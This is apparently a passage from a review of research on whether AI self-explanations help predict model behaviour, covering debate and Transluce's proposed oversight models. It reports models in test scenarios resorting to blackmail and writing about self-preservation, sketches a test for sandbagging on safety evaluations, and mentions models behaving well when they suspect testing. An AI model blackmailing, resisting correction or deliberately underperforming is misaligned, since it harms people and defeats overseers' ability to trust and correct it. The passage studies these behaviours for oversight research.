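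Much of this benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer, the gain was 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanation. They take this difference, which appeared in all five families, as evidence of self-knowledge. But explanations from other families still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, either because models reason alike or because any sensible discussion of the case helps.

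Predictors can even do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had models predict how a classifier would sort short biographies by occupation. One method's explanation of "dentist" listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another's listed "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods led to the same score of 0.712 on that set of occupations, apparently because the predictors mostly did the sorting themselves. Replacing the occupations with labels such as "Class 0" was meant to prevent this, but then the best "explanation" was one that just revealed which occupation each label stood for.

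Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help model judges. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study this small, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect GPT-4's next answer. Model judges improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points on a larger set of questions, so their gains don't reliably indicate how much people would learn.

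These studies used fairly artificial questions, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour, proposed a cause, edited the prompt and reran the model to see whether the behaviour changed. Another model then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools that describe a network's internal activity than without them. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never stated that one led to the other.

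Karvonen and colleagues had more success with training. Models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour also got better at predictions in settings they hadn't trained on. Training them to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Whether the hidden reason matters

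If a reader can check an argument completely, it may not matter how it was produced. A proof can be valid whether the model found it by insight or by luck, and the theorems about debate make no assumptions about how a debater came up with an argument. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9. The code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the true range is 2 to 11. Anyone can check this without knowing why Gemma was wrong, but the check doesn't explain the error.

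The code had named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as limits. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma's error rate fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. A programmer who knows this can expect errors in other programs with misleading names, which they couldn't have learned from a correct calculation of one function's range.

Checking a model's reasons also helps less when they could support either answer. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A reader who found the stated principle reasonable could still have wrongly predicted the second choice. One pair of answers could be chance, but Claude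 Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Developers who misidentify the cause of a behavior can also choose the wrong remedy. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. The models sometimes wrote about preserving themselves, but resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on whether the models blackmailed anyone. Developers who took the sentences at face value might try to remove a wish for self-preservation and find that the blackmail continued.

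The disagreement is partly about what the supervisor wants to decide. To accept a proof or a calculation, the supervisor needs only a sound argument. To decide whether to trust a model with other people's medical records or job applications, the supervisor needs to know what drives its answers, and a sound argument for one answer is weak evidence of that. A defender of debate could reply that an opponent can expose the hidden reason, for instance by showing the judge how the answer changes when the men and women are swapped. The judge would then be relying on an experiment as well as an argument, so the rules would have to let debaters run experiments.

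Irving expects models to partly guess and then rationalise, in which case a perfect record of their reasoning may be unattainable. Karvonen and colleagues use a less demanding standard, counting an explanation as good if it correctly predicts which changes to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, regardless of what it omits about the internal computation.

### Asking a different model

Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, plans to avoid relying on a model's account of itself. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) proposes training one model to answer questions about another, the subject model. These questions include whether the subject has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and whether its chain of thought affects its answer or only justifies one it had already reached.

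The oversight model would turn each question into a short program that tests the subject. To look for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, the example program generates 20 coding tasks and gives each one to the subject twice, once labeled as a safety test and once without the label. Another model rates the work from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

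Training would have three stages:

1. The oversight model studies a large collection of such programs and their results, and learns to predict some results from others. For example, it might learn which kinds of task make the subject sandbag.
2. Reinforcement learning teaches it to reason through harder questions whose answers a program can verify.
3. Further training teaches it to turn questions in ordinary language into programs.

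A person could then run the program instead of trusting the oversight model. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong", because running a program always gives its true result. This is true of what the program measures, but that may not be what the person asked about. For example, the label in the sandbagging test might simply distract the subject, or the model that rates the work might be unreliable. People would still have to judge whether a test answers their question, though a few lines of code are easier to examine than a model's private reasoning.

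There is some evidence that an outside model can do this job. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither showed any sign of useful inside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanation had an advantage, but only of about two to four points. An outside model would therefore be at only a small disadvantage. But it would need a large set of experiments on each subject model, and developers often replace their models.

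The plan depends on the hypothesis that programs of this kind can express any well-defined question about a model's behaviour. Some of the most important questions will test that hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. Editing the prompt can remove the obvious signs of a test, but it can't show directly whether the model had noticed them.
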